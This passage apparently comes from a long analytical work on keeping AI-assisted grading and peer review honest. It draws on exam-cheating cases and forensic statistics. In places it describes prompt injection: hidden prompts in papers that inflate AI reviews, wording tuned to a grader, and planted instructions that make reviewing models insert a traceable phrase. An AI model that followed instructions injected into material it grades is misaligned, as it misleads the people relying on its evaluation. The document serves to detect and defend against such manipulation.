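The same study looked at metareviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up the reviews and recommends a decision. For papers with equal reviewer scores, AI-assisted metareviews recommended acceptance more often than human ones, but fully AI-generated metareviews tended to be harsher. Copying the model's verdict should have made senior reviewers harsher too, so it probably doesn't explain the extra acceptances. The cause could be some other effect of AI assistance or a difference in the people who choose to use it.

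### The AAAI-26 pilot

In both of those studies, reviewers used AI on their own initiative. AAAI instead provided official, clearly labelled AI reviews for all 22,977 papers that reached full review, alongside at least two human reviews each (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It produced all the reviews in under a day for less than $1 a paper.

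The team tested the system on papers into which a model had inserted errors. The system's reviews identified 64% of the 783 errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. A person who relied entirely on the system's reviews would have missed about a third of the errors.

In a survey about a pilot of AI reviewing, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. In written comments, the most common complaint specific to the pilot was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly. This suggests using the AI grader to find errors and leaving people to judge importance, which is also where a paper's framing can most easily mislead a model.

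In 13.8% of responses, committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while in 55.6% they said it hadn't. Those figures probably understate the AI review's influence, because people often don't notice what has swayed them. The survey was also voluntary and drew 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews from a committee of more than 28,000.

A review that correctly points out a broken proof should change a reader's mind, but a manipulated review might do so just as easily. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could turn some rejections into acceptances, though their experiments measured only the AI reviews and involved no human decision-makers. They also found that when the rewritten abstracts succeeded, repeated AI reviews of the same paper tended to agree more closely with one another. An editor who treats agreement among AI reviews as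 a sign of reliability would then trust the manipulated score more than the honest one.

### Before or after the human decides

Showing the reader the machine score first saves the most time, because the reader can go straight to the problems the AI review raises. This is useful when the review is right. But the reader then starts from the AI's opinion, and the operator can no longer tell what the reader would have thought without it.

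If the reader has to submit a score before seeing the AI review, the operator gets an independent score to compare with the threshold. The operator should then let the reader see the review and revise the score, but should ask for a specific reason and keep both versions. The reason should be something like "I missed the error in the second proof", not "the AI liked it more than I did". Scoring first takes longer because the reader has to form a view of the whole submission without help.

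AAAI left scores out of its AI reviews, a partial measure that an operator can combine with either order. This removes the number that readers might drift towards, but they can still tell when a review is glowing.

None of these studies compares the two orders directly. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, designed a randomised experiment for 2026 in which reviewers work without help, use a language model freely, or use one with more structured guidance. Senior reviewers assess the reviews without knowing which condition each came from. The experiment should show whether assistance improves reviews, but it doesn't vary at what point reviewers see the model's opinion or whether someone has manipulated it.

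An operator can run the missing experiment with the pairs from its own manipulation trial. Every reader gets the original submission, along with the AI review of either the original or the manipulated version. Half the readers, chosen at random, see the AI review before scoring. The other half see it afterwards and can then revise their scores. If manipulation raises the machine score by 1.3 points and the final human score by 0.4, about 30% of the inflation is carrying over into the human scores. Comparing that percentage between the two groups would show how much scoring first protects against manipulation. The operator should tell readers in advance that some AI reviews may be misleading and keep the trial's scores out of real decisions.

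## Separating those who gain from those who grade

Filters, secrecy and second readers protect a grader from manipulation by submitters. They do much less if the people running the evaluation also want high scores, because those people can choose the grader, read its instructions and change marks afterwards. School exams in New York, Italy and Atlanta show how staff can distort results, and how much the distortion depends on who handles the papers.

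### Teachers marking their own school's exams

High-school students in New York State need to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. For years, teachers at the student's own school marked the papers, though not necessarily the student's own teacher. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010.

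Too few scores fell just below the pass marks of 55 and 65, and too many landed on or just above them. According to Andrews (2016), students were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Students couldn't aim for a 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores. Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, which amounted to about 6% of all exams.

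The marking rules made this easier. Teachers had to re-mark maths and science papers that scored from 60 to 64, but not those that scored slightly above 65. Such a rule catches errors that hurt students but misses errors that help them.

In February 2011, newspapers exposed the pattern, and in May the state banned the second marking. The next year, some of the city's schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites. The table shows the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers inflated.

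| June exams | Who marked | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with second marking of near-fails | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school, no second marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central sites for pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |

By June 2013 every school used central marking, and the manipulation had apparently disappeared.

Publicity may explain part of the fall in 2011, since teachers knew reporters were looking. The comparison in 2012 is cleaner because both groups had lived through the same scandal and worked under the same ban. Schools weren't assigned to the pilot at random, but the two groups had similar earlier results. Nobody can tell whether central marking would have worked without the ban, because no school tried it.

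The teachers seem to have acted mainly out of sympathy. Schools with poor grades from the city inflated scores about as often as schools with good ones. In a randomised experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to Regents results, the rate of score inflation was 41.3% in the bonus schools and 44.2% in the others. Wanting to spare a student you know is also a conflict of interest, and an institution that looks only for people with money at stake would have missed these teachers.

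### External examiners in Italy

In 2010, Italy's national testing institute, INVALSI, ran something close to an ideal experiment. It tested every class in the second and fifth grades and sent external examiners to a random sample of about 2,000 of the 30,000 classes in each grade. The examiner watched the test, copied the pupils' answers onto the official answer sheets and sent them to INVALSI. In the other classes, the test was supervised by a teacher from the same school who taught neither that class nor the subject, but the class's own teacher helped copy out the answers.

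*When the Cat is Near, the Mice Won't Play* (Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco, 2012) compares results in schools with and without an examiner. In fifth-grade maths, pupils in schools without an examiner got 65.1% of answers right. Having an examiner in the room lowered this by 3.6 percentage points on average, by 1.7 points in the north and 6.0 in the south. It lowered second-graders' scores by 5.4 points.

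In a questionnaire, fifth-graders with an examiner were slightly less likely to say they had been too nervous to find the answers, which suggests that having a stranger in the room did not make them more nervous. Pupils without an examiner also gave more similar answers, as they would if they had copied or if a teacher had helped them.

The examiner both watched the test and copied out the answers, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Dee and colleagues cite later work in which Angrist, Battistin and Vuri attribute some of the manipulation in southern Italy to teachers who cut corners when transcribing answers. Either way, using a different teacher from the same school didn't provide enough separation.

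Scores also fell by 0.8 points in classes without an examiner when another class in the school had one. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that teachers feared the examiner might look in, or didn't want their classes to outscore a colleague's honest one. This spillover was small, so checking one class did little to keep the others honest.

### Atlanta

In Atlanta, staff had much more to fear from low scores. Georgia judged its schools partly by a multiple-choice test, the CRCT. Schools received the test papers several days early, and the principal was responsible for how the school ran the test.

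*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, which Wilson, Bowers and Hyde submitted to the governor in 2011, found cheating on the 2009 test in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They identified 178 teachers and principals as involved, and 82 of them confessed. Some had given pupils answers during the test, and others had met afterwards to erase wrong answers and fill in the right ones. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that 12 educators stood trial and that a jury convicted 11 of them of racketeering in 2015.

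The district set targets that rose each year from the previous year's results, so one year's false scores made the next year's target harder to reach honestly. The superintendent threatened to replace principals who missed their targets for three years, and replaced 90% of principals during her tenure. Staff could also earn bonuses of up to $2,000, but Wilson and colleagues thought fear of dismissal and public humiliation mattered far more.

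Parks Middle School had a separate testing coordinator who would not allow cheating. According to the investigators, the principal took him out for a "retirement lunch" so that teachers could change answers. One teacher first photographed the coordinator's office in order to put everything back in its place. As the coordinator's boss, the principal controlled the building and could arrange for him to be elsewhere.

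People who reported cheating had to report it to officials who wanted good results. One test monitor said he had noted on his form that teachers were pointing out answers, and that a senior official had made him redo it without that note. He was later reprimanded after pupils at another school told him their teacher had given them answers. The Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011) dates the first clear warnings to the winter of 2005–06, more than three years before the 2009 test.

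When the state's figures for erased answers became public, the school board set up a commission, and the board's chair insisted on joining it. The accounting firm that interviewed staff for the commission didn't have the state's figures to show them, and nobody confessed. The governor's investigators then got 82 confessions. Besides being independent, these investigators had state agents, conducted more than 2,100 interviews and could show teachers the figures. The governor had also said that teachers who told the truth should not face prosecution, so independence alone doesn't explain the difference. But a district that feared what its own inquiry might find had little reason to give it such advantages.

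Outside supervision seems to have helped. In 2010 the state sent monitors to some schools, and the share of classes at Parks with suspicious numbers of corrected answers fell from 89.5% to 4%. At Cook Elementary, which had monitors and a new principal, the share fell from 40.7% to 5%. Cook's old principal, whom the investigators accused of coordinating the cheating, had moved to a school without monitors, where the share rose from 3.9% to 19.4%. These changes could mean that monitors stop cheating, but they could equally mean that the principal took the practice with him.

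Atlanta was an extreme case, but not the only one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *School test cheating thrives while investigations languish* cites a teacher who said an administrator in East St. Louis wanted pupils to mark their answers lightly so that later erasures wouldn't show.

### Who should do what in an AI-assisted evaluation

An AI grader that reads essays without names on them removes one cause of the Regents problem, which is graders' sympathy for students they know. But people still choose, run and audit the grader, investigate suspect submissions, and hear appeals. Each job gives someone with a stake in the result a different way to distort it.

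**Choosing the grader** includes setting its instructions and pass mark. This choice can affect results more than any manipulation by submitters. Guo found that even a new version of the same model can accept far fewer papers. A developer that picks the AI judge for its own model can try several judges and publish the most flattering result. Someone with no stake in the scores should choose the judge. If that isn't possible, the developer should name the judge publicly before seeing any results.

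Whoever **runs the grader** can raise an essay's score without changing a word of it. A school judged by its pass rate could have failed essays graded again, as the Regents rule required for near-fails, and keep the first passing score. Suppose an essay deserves a score half a point below the pass mark, and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed. If *p* is the chance that one run gives a pass, the chance of at least one pass in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table uses the same standard deviations as before, 0.5 points for a steady grader and 1.24 points for an unsteady one.

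| Runs allowed | Chance of a pass, steady grader | Chance of a pass, unsteady grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 29% | 57% |
| 5 | 58% | 88% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |

The operator can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance, averaging all of them and keeping a log that the staff who run the grader can't edit. If teachers can overrule the machine but review only the essays that just failed, they can recreate the Regents pattern by hand. They should also review essays that just passed, without knowing which are which.

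**Auditing the grader** means running manipulation trials and checking that the operator used the grader it announced. A vendor that reports its own product's robustness has an incentive to choose weak attacks, or to stop testing when the results look good. Academic researchers have a similar incentive when they test their own defences, and Nasr and colleagues showed, by attacking such defences, how much these tests can overstate the protection.

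Hiring an outside expert isn't enough if the client controls what happens to the report. Atlanta's school district obtained two outside reviews of its test gains. It published the favourable one, which was based on a two-day visit without classroom observations, and withheld the other. An audit contract should therefore let the auditor choose the attacks and publish the results whatever they are, after giving the vendor a short time to fix any weaknesses.

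Investigating suspect submissions can cost an institution money. A journal that charges authors only when it accepts a paper loses a fee whenever an investigation leads to a rejection, and it gains fees when its grader is too generous. If manipulation gets an extra 5% of 1,000 manuscripts accepted, the journal collects 50 more fees. This doesn't show that such journals ignore manipulation, but the person who investigates shouldn't have a revenue target. Charging for submission instead would weaken the incentive, though rejected authors would then have to pay too.

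An institution with a stake in the outcome can accuse too many people as well as too few. After the Atlanta commission reported, the district sent complaints about 108 educators to the state licensing body. Most cited only a high score on a statistical index. When investigators asked district officials about the index, none of them could explain it. Senior staff acknowledged that public relations had played a part. Investigators therefore also need to be independent of the institution's wish to look tough.

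Someone who neither ran the grader nor investigated the case should hear appeals. This person needs the original file and the log of every run, because an appeal based on the investigator's summary would depend on the decision it is meant to check.

A small school or workshop can't hire five separate teams. It could swap duties with a similar institution, so that each audits the other's grader and hears the other's appeals. They shouldn't be close partners, or they may be reluctant to find fault with each other.

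### ICML's rules and its list of offenders

ICML has put some of this separation in place. Its 2026 rules, *Peer-review Ethics*, assign suspected misconduct to the program chairs, an integrity chair or the oversight committee. The program chairs also run the conference, so they have to fill a programme and keep to a schedule. In 2025, those pressures counted in favour of the papers with hidden prompts. An integrity chair can give such a case more attention, but the rules don't specify which cases must go to that person or provide a separate appeal.

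Committee members, including the program chairs, can't help decide on papers by people with whom they have close ties. Authors must also disclose financial conflicts, such as industry funding for work that evaluates the funder's product. The program chairs and integrity chair see these disclosures, but reviewers normally don't, which protects anonymity. But a reviewer may therefore not know that a model's developer paid for its evaluation. Accepted papers must include a short statement of conflicts and funding, which gives readers information the reviewers normally didn't have.

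ICML also keeps a list of people it finds to have broken its ethics rules, and it may share the list with other conferences, journals or organisations that ask for it to help them make decisions. Without such sharing, an author caught at one conference can send the next paper to another that doesn't know about the first case.

One conference's mistake could follow a person to other conferences. Co-authors are especially at risk because ICML's rules allow it to reject a paper over a prompt injection even if some authors didn't know about it. A list that treated everyone on the paper alike would label innocent people as cheats. The rules set no expiry date for an entry and no procedure for correcting one.

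A safer list would contain only people whom an investigation had found personally responsible, and only after any appeal. Each entry would state what the person did and lapse after a fixed time. Other venues could ask about a particular author instead of receiving every name, and ICML could tell that author who had asked. A venue should treat the answer as a reason to examine the author's next submission more closely, not as a substitute for examining it.

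### What separation costs

Sending outsiders to watch every exam is expensive. Bertoni and colleagues thought it unfeasible to put an examiner in every Italian class, and suggested using the experiment's results to correct the average scores of schools without one. This correction may be good enough for comparing regions, but it would lower the scores of honest classes too.

AI grading makes outside checks much cheaper. An Italian examiner had to be in the room on the day, so the sample had to be drawn beforehand. An auditor can wait until the scores are final before choosing which saved files to regrade, so staff can't behave well only where they expect a check. At the 5.8 cents per review mentioned earlier, regrading 1,000 submissions once would cost $58. The larger expense is paying people to investigate the discrepancies.

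The submission system must send the auditor a copy directly when the submitter uploads the file. If the staff who run the grader supply the copies, they can alter them first, as Atlanta's teachers altered answer sheets before handing them in. But a second copy creates a privacy risk, since essays can contain personal details and manuscripts contain unpublished ideas. Removing names and deleting the files after the appeals deadline would reduce that risk.

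Independent investigations are also slow. Atlanta's commission reported in August 2010, nearly three months after its original deadline, and the governor's investigators took until June 2011. Meanwhile, some children went without remedial teaching because their false scores made it seem they didn't need it. An institution can save time by appointing its investigator before the first case arrives and giving that person authority to put a result on hold.

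A more serious objection is that outside graders lack local knowledge. A teacher may know that a capable student was ill on the day of the exam, while a marker across the city sees only a score of 63. Dee and colleagues estimate that when teachers inflated a student's Regents score, the student's chance of graduating rose by 16.7 percentage points. They also cite a Romanian study in which cameras in exam rooms reduced fraud but led to fewer poor students going to college.

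But the teachers' leniency also did harm, and they applied it unevenly. Students with inflated scores were 9.8 percentage points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma, probably because they had moved on without learning the basics. Near the pass mark, teachers were less likely to inflate the scores of students who had many absences or a record of bad behaviour.

Retakes partly replaced what the teachers had been doing. After the reforms, the first-attempt pass rate fell by 27 points among students scoring near the pass mark, but the gap narrowed to 11 points within two years as students studied and tried again. More of them also went on to score 75 or higher. An institution can let teachers submit evidence of illness or other difficulties to an independent panel, which can offer a retake without changing the mark.

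## Flagging suspect submissions

Testing programmes use data forensics to decide which of several thousand submissions to examine when there has been no tip-off. They analyse responses and scores for patterns that honest work would rarely produce. Gorham and Woo (2011), in *The Importance of Data Forensic Applications in Today's Testing Programs*, explain that most of these methods rely on "reasonableness", the tendency of ordinary exam sittings to produce results like earlier ones. A programme therefore needs records of ordinary results to identify unusual ones. A new exam can use records from a similar exam until it has enough of its own.

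### Signs of cheating in exam data

The *Handbook of Quantitative Methods for Detecting Cheating on Tests* (Cizek and Wollack, 2017) divides these methods into three groups, used to look for copied or odd answers, for advance knowledge of the questions, and for tampering and unusual gains.

Candidates who copy from each other, or from the same stolen key, give the same answers. Shared wrong answers are better evidence than shared right ones, because two people who know the material will agree on the right answers anyway. Suppose two candidates miss the same ten questions, each with three wrong options. If the wrong options are equally attractive, the chance that the candidates chose the same one every time is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. Now suppose one wrong option on each question attracts 70% of the people who miss it, and the other two attract 15% each. The chance of a match is then 0.7²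 + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% per question, and about 1 in 520 for all ten. Analysts therefore have to estimate how popular each wrong answer is before they call a match improbable.

A submission can also be suspect because the candidate solved hard questions but missed easy ones. In the Rasch model, a standard model of test-taking, a candidate of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(*b* − *θ*)). Suppose she gets exactly one of two questions right, and their difficulties are −2 and 2. Under the model, she is exp(4), or about 55, times more likely to have solved the easy one than the hard one, whatever her ability. An exam contains many such pairs, so everyone produces a few reversals, where they solve the harder question and miss the easier one. A candidate who produces many may have seen the hard questions beforehand, but she may also have followed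 an unusual syllabus or skipped a page.

Honest candidates don't always improve their answers when they change them, but someone who tampers with an answer sheet mostly changes wrong answers to right ones. The Law School Admission Council's *Optimal Detection of Aberrant Answer Changes* describes a test that compares a candidate's performance on the answers she changed with her performance on those she didn't. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) describes the case of Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut. In 1996 the firm that scored its exam found up to five times as many erasures there as at other schools in the district, and 89% of them changed a wrong answer to a right one. Scores fell significantly when the pupils retook the test.

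Computerised exams also record how long each answer took. A candidate who solves a long problem correctly in four seconds probably recognised it. Gorham and Woo note that a general drop in response times can have an innocent cause, such as a software update that accidentally gives everyone an online calculator.

A very good result on a retake is suspicious if the candidate failed badly shortly before. The candidate may have studied hard, bought the questions or sent somebody else to take the test. Some programmes automatically hold such a result until a specialist finds a satisfactory explanation.

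### Two indicators in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt combined several of these signs to look for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test, between 1993 and 2000. The data covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each class once a year. They didn't have the answer sheets themselves, so they couldn't look for erasures.

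Their first indicator was a rise in scores that didn't last. If a teacher changes her pupils' answers, their scores jump that year but they learn nothing extra, so they should do poorly the next year relative to the inflated score. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

score indicator = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

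A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71, out of a maximum of 2. A class with an excellent teacher might be at the 95th percentile and then the 60th, for a score of 1.06. Squaring the terms gives extra weight to extreme rises and falls.

The second indicator was suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt first used each pupil's background and other test scores to predict how likely the pupil was to choose each option. They then ranked classes on four measures:

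- the least probable block of identical answers to consecutive questions
- how closely pupils' answers agreed over the whole test
- how much that agreement varied from question to question
- how often pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right, compared with others who had the same total score

The combined score is the sum of the squares of the four ranks. Ten bright pupils all getting the first five questions right is unremarkable, because the early questions are usually easy. A whole class of weak pupils giving the same correct answers to the last five is much more suspicious.

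An honest class may have suspicious answers or a large temporary gain, but honest classes should seldom be extreme on both. In most of the data, classes with more suspicious answers were only slightly more likely to have a large temporary gain, but that likelihood rose steeply among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the gradual trend from the middle of the distribution to the top and attributed the excess above that trend to cheating.

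A simple calculation comes close to their result. About 1.3% of classes were above the 95th percentile on both indicators for a given subject test. If the indicators were unrelated, only 0.25% (5% × 5%) would have been. The difference is about one percentage point, compared with their estimate of 1.1% using the same cutoffs. Other cutoffs gave estimates of up to 2.1%. Each class took four subject tests, and they estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes had cheated on at least one.

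Estimating how many classes cheated is much safer than listing which ones did. On the simple calculation, about one in five of the classes above both cutoffs (0.25 out of 1.3) would be there by chance. The estimate also assumes that the two indicators are related in the same way among all honest classes, including the most unusual ones, and nobody can check this assumption directly.

Jacob and Levitt did check their method indirectly. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating. When they simulated good teaching that raised scores by six questions for half the class, it wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time. But it missed a lot of simulated cheating. It detected 4% of cases in which a teacher corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, and fewer than 60% of cases in which a teacher corrected six for half the class. The true rate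 of cheating was therefore probably higher than the estimate.

### Retesting the suspects

In 2002 the head of Chicago's schools, who had read the research, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for a retest. The next year's scores didn't exist yet, so they chose classes based on the 2002 gains and suspicious answers. Specially trained district staff gave a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results.

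The district retested 117 classes. Besides the suspect classes, these included 17 with large gains but no suspicious answers and 24 chosen at random. The table shows the reading results, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. For the random group, it combines reading and maths because each class retook only one of the two.

| Type of class | Classes | Gain from 2001 to 2002 | Change on the retest |
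|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 39 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only | 20 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains only | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The two comparison groups matter because pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count. Philip Hansen, the district's chief accountability officer, told The Chicago Reporter that pupils rarely do as well on a retest. But the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points, so lack of effort can't explain the 16.2 points lost by the most suspicious classes. Over 80% of the most suspicious classes lost more than seven points in reading, while no class with large gains and ordinary answers did. The contrast was weaker in maths, where the most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points and those with large gains but ordinary answers lost 3.3.

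The retests also showed that the four measures of suspicious answers, which the original method had weighted equally, differed in how well they predicted a fall in scores. The best predictor was getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Classes in the top 1% on that measure lost about ten points more than classes with ordinary answers. Identical blocks of answers look incriminating but were a weak predictor, and variation in agreement between questions predicted almost nothing.

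Four more classes were retested because of anonymous tips. Their results had not looked suspicious enough to be selected statistically, but their reading scores fell by an average of 6.8 points. Four classes are too few to prove much, but an operator should both search for manipulation and give people a way to report it.

The district investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls. It eventually fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper.

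### Counterparts for AI graders

An essay has no answer key, so an operator can't apply most of these formulas directly. The reasoning behind them suggests signs to look for, but researchers have tested few of these signs on manipulated submissions.

| Sign in an exam | Possible counterpart for an AI grader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Result that doesn't fit the candidate's ability | Machine score far above the human score | Tested for catching scoring errors; analogy for manipulation |
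| Gain that disappears on a retest | Score that falls after a neutral paraphrase | Analogy |
| Same improbable answers | Same unusual text in unrelated submissions | Searches for known phrases have found real cases; otherwise analogy |
| Changes from wrong to right | Late revision that raises the score without new results | Analogy |
| Very fast correct answers | Many near-identical trial gradings before submission | Analogy |

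**Gaps between machine and human scores** are the easiest sign of manipulation to collect, because check scoring already produces them. But if 1% of submissions are manipulated, only about one in ten of those flagged by the two-point threshold from the earlier example will have been manipulated, even if each manipulation adds three points. A gap is a good reason to read a submission again, but on its own it is very weak evidence of misconduct.

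Grading a neutral paraphrase of a submission is the closest thing to Chicago's retest. Gharami and colleagues proposed grading altered copies to detect injected instructions, but the method might also detect wording tuned to the grader. If an author has tried dozens of wordings to find the one that scores highest, a paraphrase should lose some of that advantage, and an unusually large fall in score might reveal it.

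The closest evidence comes from a different problem, detecting AI-written peer reviews. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested which phrases survived when a second model paraphrased such reviews. Fixed opening sentences never survived, while invented citations survived at least 94% of the time. Paraphrasing might similarly destroy one injected instruction and preserve another.

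Honest work may lose points too, especially if the paraphrase is clumsy or changes a claim, so the operator has to paraphrase a sample of trusted submissions first to learn how far their scores normally fall. Grading noise also limits what the test can detect. With four gradings of each version, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.35 points for the steady grader in the earlier examples and 0.88 for the unsteady one. A fall of 1.3 points is 3.7 standard deviations for the steady grader, which is hard to explain by noise, but only 1.5 for the unsteady one.

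**Text shared across unrelated submissions** can reveal manipulation, much as identical wrong answers can reveal copying. Lin found nearly identical instructions in many of the 18 preprints with hidden prompts. An exam candidate who doesn't know the questions in advance has to prepare wording that works on any of them, as Li, Filippov and colleagues assumed in their experiments. The same 40 words in a chemistry answer and an essay on poetry would be very hard to explain as ordinary work.

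Before comparing submissions, the operator has to remove text that honest people share, such as the exam question, standard ethics statements and passages from the textbook. LSAC describes a method that uses graph theory to find groups of candidates with similar answers. An operator could likewise link each pair of submissions that share an unusual passage, then look for clusters. This won't catch someone who has a model word each submission differently, or presentation gaming that leaves no common text.

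Comparing successive versions of a document takes little effort and might have caught the hidden text reportedly added to a revised manuscript of the retracted biomechanics paper. Logs of trial gradings could reveal repeated searches, the method that raised scores most in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but only if the submitter practised on the operator's own system.

An operator can test which of these signs work by copying the Chicago design. Examiners would closely check some flagged submissions, some high-scoring ones without flags and some chosen at random, without knowing which group each came from. The other two groups would show how often the examiners find fault with ordinary work.

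### When manipulation is rare

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. PIGuard, the best guard model in Li, Filippov and colleagues' tests, caught 93.9% of hand-written injected instructions, and 99.6% of its flags were correct. The reported accuracy fits a test set in which half the answers were manipulated. On such a set, the false-positive rate *f* follows from the detection rate *t* and the share of correct flags:

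*f* = *t* × (1 − 0.996)/0.996 = 0.0038

PIGuard therefore wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. Real exams won't have one manipulated answer for every honest one. If *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of all submissions that are manipulated, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies this formula to 100,000 submissions.

| Base rate | Manipulated submissions caught | Honest submissions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
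|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46,950 | 190 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 9,390 | 342 | 96% |
| 1% | 939 | 376 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 380 | 20% |

The detector is equally good in every row. At a base rate of 0.1%, four out of five people it flags have done nothing wrong, because there are 999 honest submissions for each manipulated one.

Nobody knows the rate of manipulation in any large evaluation. ICML's organisers found a handful of hidden prompts among more than 3,000 accepted papers in 2025, which suggests that the rate of crude injection was closer to 0.1% than 1%, though they may have missed some. The rate could be much higher in an online course where students share tricks. An operator can estimate it by having people carefully examine a random sample, but at a true rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain only one case on average.

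A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 90% of the manipulated submissions that PIGuard flags and 1% of the honest ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 85 manipulated submissions and four honest ones would remain flagged, so roughly 95% of the remaining flags would be correct. Jacob and Levitt relied on the same principle when they required both odd answers and odd gains. Two guard models trained on similar examples might both flag a security paper that quotes an attack, so the second would do little to protect its author. Comparing the file with the visible page would be a better second check for hidden text.

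### Correcting for many tests

Forensic analysts usually express how suspicious a submission looks as a *p*-value, the probability that an honest submission would look at least that suspicious. Flagging only submissions with a *p*-value below 1% would still flag, on average, ten of every 1,000 honest submissions. The chance of flagging none of the 1,000 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag in the whole set. The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag among 1,000 submissions below 5%, the operator flags only those with a *p*-value below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. If scores vary normally, this raises the threshold from 2.3 standard deviations to 3.9. The fall of 3.7 standard deviations after a paraphrase would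 no longer reach the threshold. With eight gradings of each version instead of four, the same fall in score would be 5.2 standard deviations, well above the threshold.

The Holm correction is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction. The operator sorts the *p*-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. When only a few of many submissions are real cases, the two corrections give almost the same result.

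The number of tests can be much larger than the number of submissions. Checking every pair among 1,000 exam scripts takes 499,500 comparisons. If each pair had missed the same ten questions, about eight pairs would give ten identical wrong answers by chance, even though the chance for any one pair is only 1 in 59,049. An analyst who tries five different statistics on each submission and reports the most suspicious result also has to count all five as tests.

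An operator who is only deciding what a person should read next can use a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *i* at which the *p*-value is no larger than *i*/*n* times the acceptable share, where *n* is the number of tests, and flags everything up to that position. With 1,000 submissions and an acceptable share of 10%, the threshold at position 20 is 0.10 × 20/1,000 = 0.002. If the 20th-smallest *p*-value is 0.0018 and no later one qualifies, the operator flags 20 submissions. On average, no more than about two of those flags should be wrong. That is acceptable when a flag leads to another reading, but not when it leads directly to a penalty.

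### Planting a random phrase

At ICML 2026 a flag did lead to a penalty, but for reviewers rather than authors. The organisers used planted markers, signals that an institution hides in a document to reveal whether a model has processed it. They adapted the method from work by Rao and colleagues, including Nihar Shah, who was the conference's scientific integrity chair.

The organiser hides an instruction in each paper for any model that reads it to include a certain phrase in its review. If the phrase were the same unusual word for every paper, and only 1% of honest reviews contained it, a conference with 10,000 honest reviews would falsely flag about 100 of them. It would also keep flagging the same people, since someone who likes the word will use it again.

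Rao and colleagues instead draw the phrase at random for each review from a large list. If an honest review happens to contain *k* of the *N* phrases on the list, the chance that it contains the drawn phrase is *k*/*N*, because the draw is independent of what the reviewer wrote. This holds for any writing style, so the organiser needs no data on how people normally write. To keep the false-positive rate below a chosen level *α*, the organiser doesn't flag any review that contains more than *αN* of the phrases.

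The published version of *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* shows why the random draw matters. Of 10,022 reviews written for ICLR 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 99.8% contained at least one term from a list of 1,000 rare technical terms, but only 0.4% contained the term randomly assigned to them.

The team also tried 1,200 possible opening phrases and 109,989 invented citations, each made of a surname and a year. When the instruction was in white text, models included the citation in an average of 98.6% of reviews.

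Even with the long list of citations, the Bonferroni correction cannot flag any review. The smallest *p*-value a review can have is 1/109,989, or about 0.000009. To keep the family-wise error rate below 5% over 10,022 reviews, the correction requires a *p*-value of at most 0.05/10,022, or about 0.000005. The Holm correction cannot flag any review either, because its first step uses the same threshold.

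Rao and colleagues solved this by counting how often any phrase from the list appears in any of the reviews, before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper. If the total is *T*, the chance of even one false flag is at most *T*/*N*. The ICLR 2021 reviews contained about 320 of the citations, an average of 0.032 per review, so the bound is 320/109,989, or 0.3%. If the total is too high, the software sets aside the reviews or phrases that contribute most to it. Bonferroni, by contrast, divides the permitted error equally among all reviews, including the great majority that contain no listed phrase and so can't produce a false flag.

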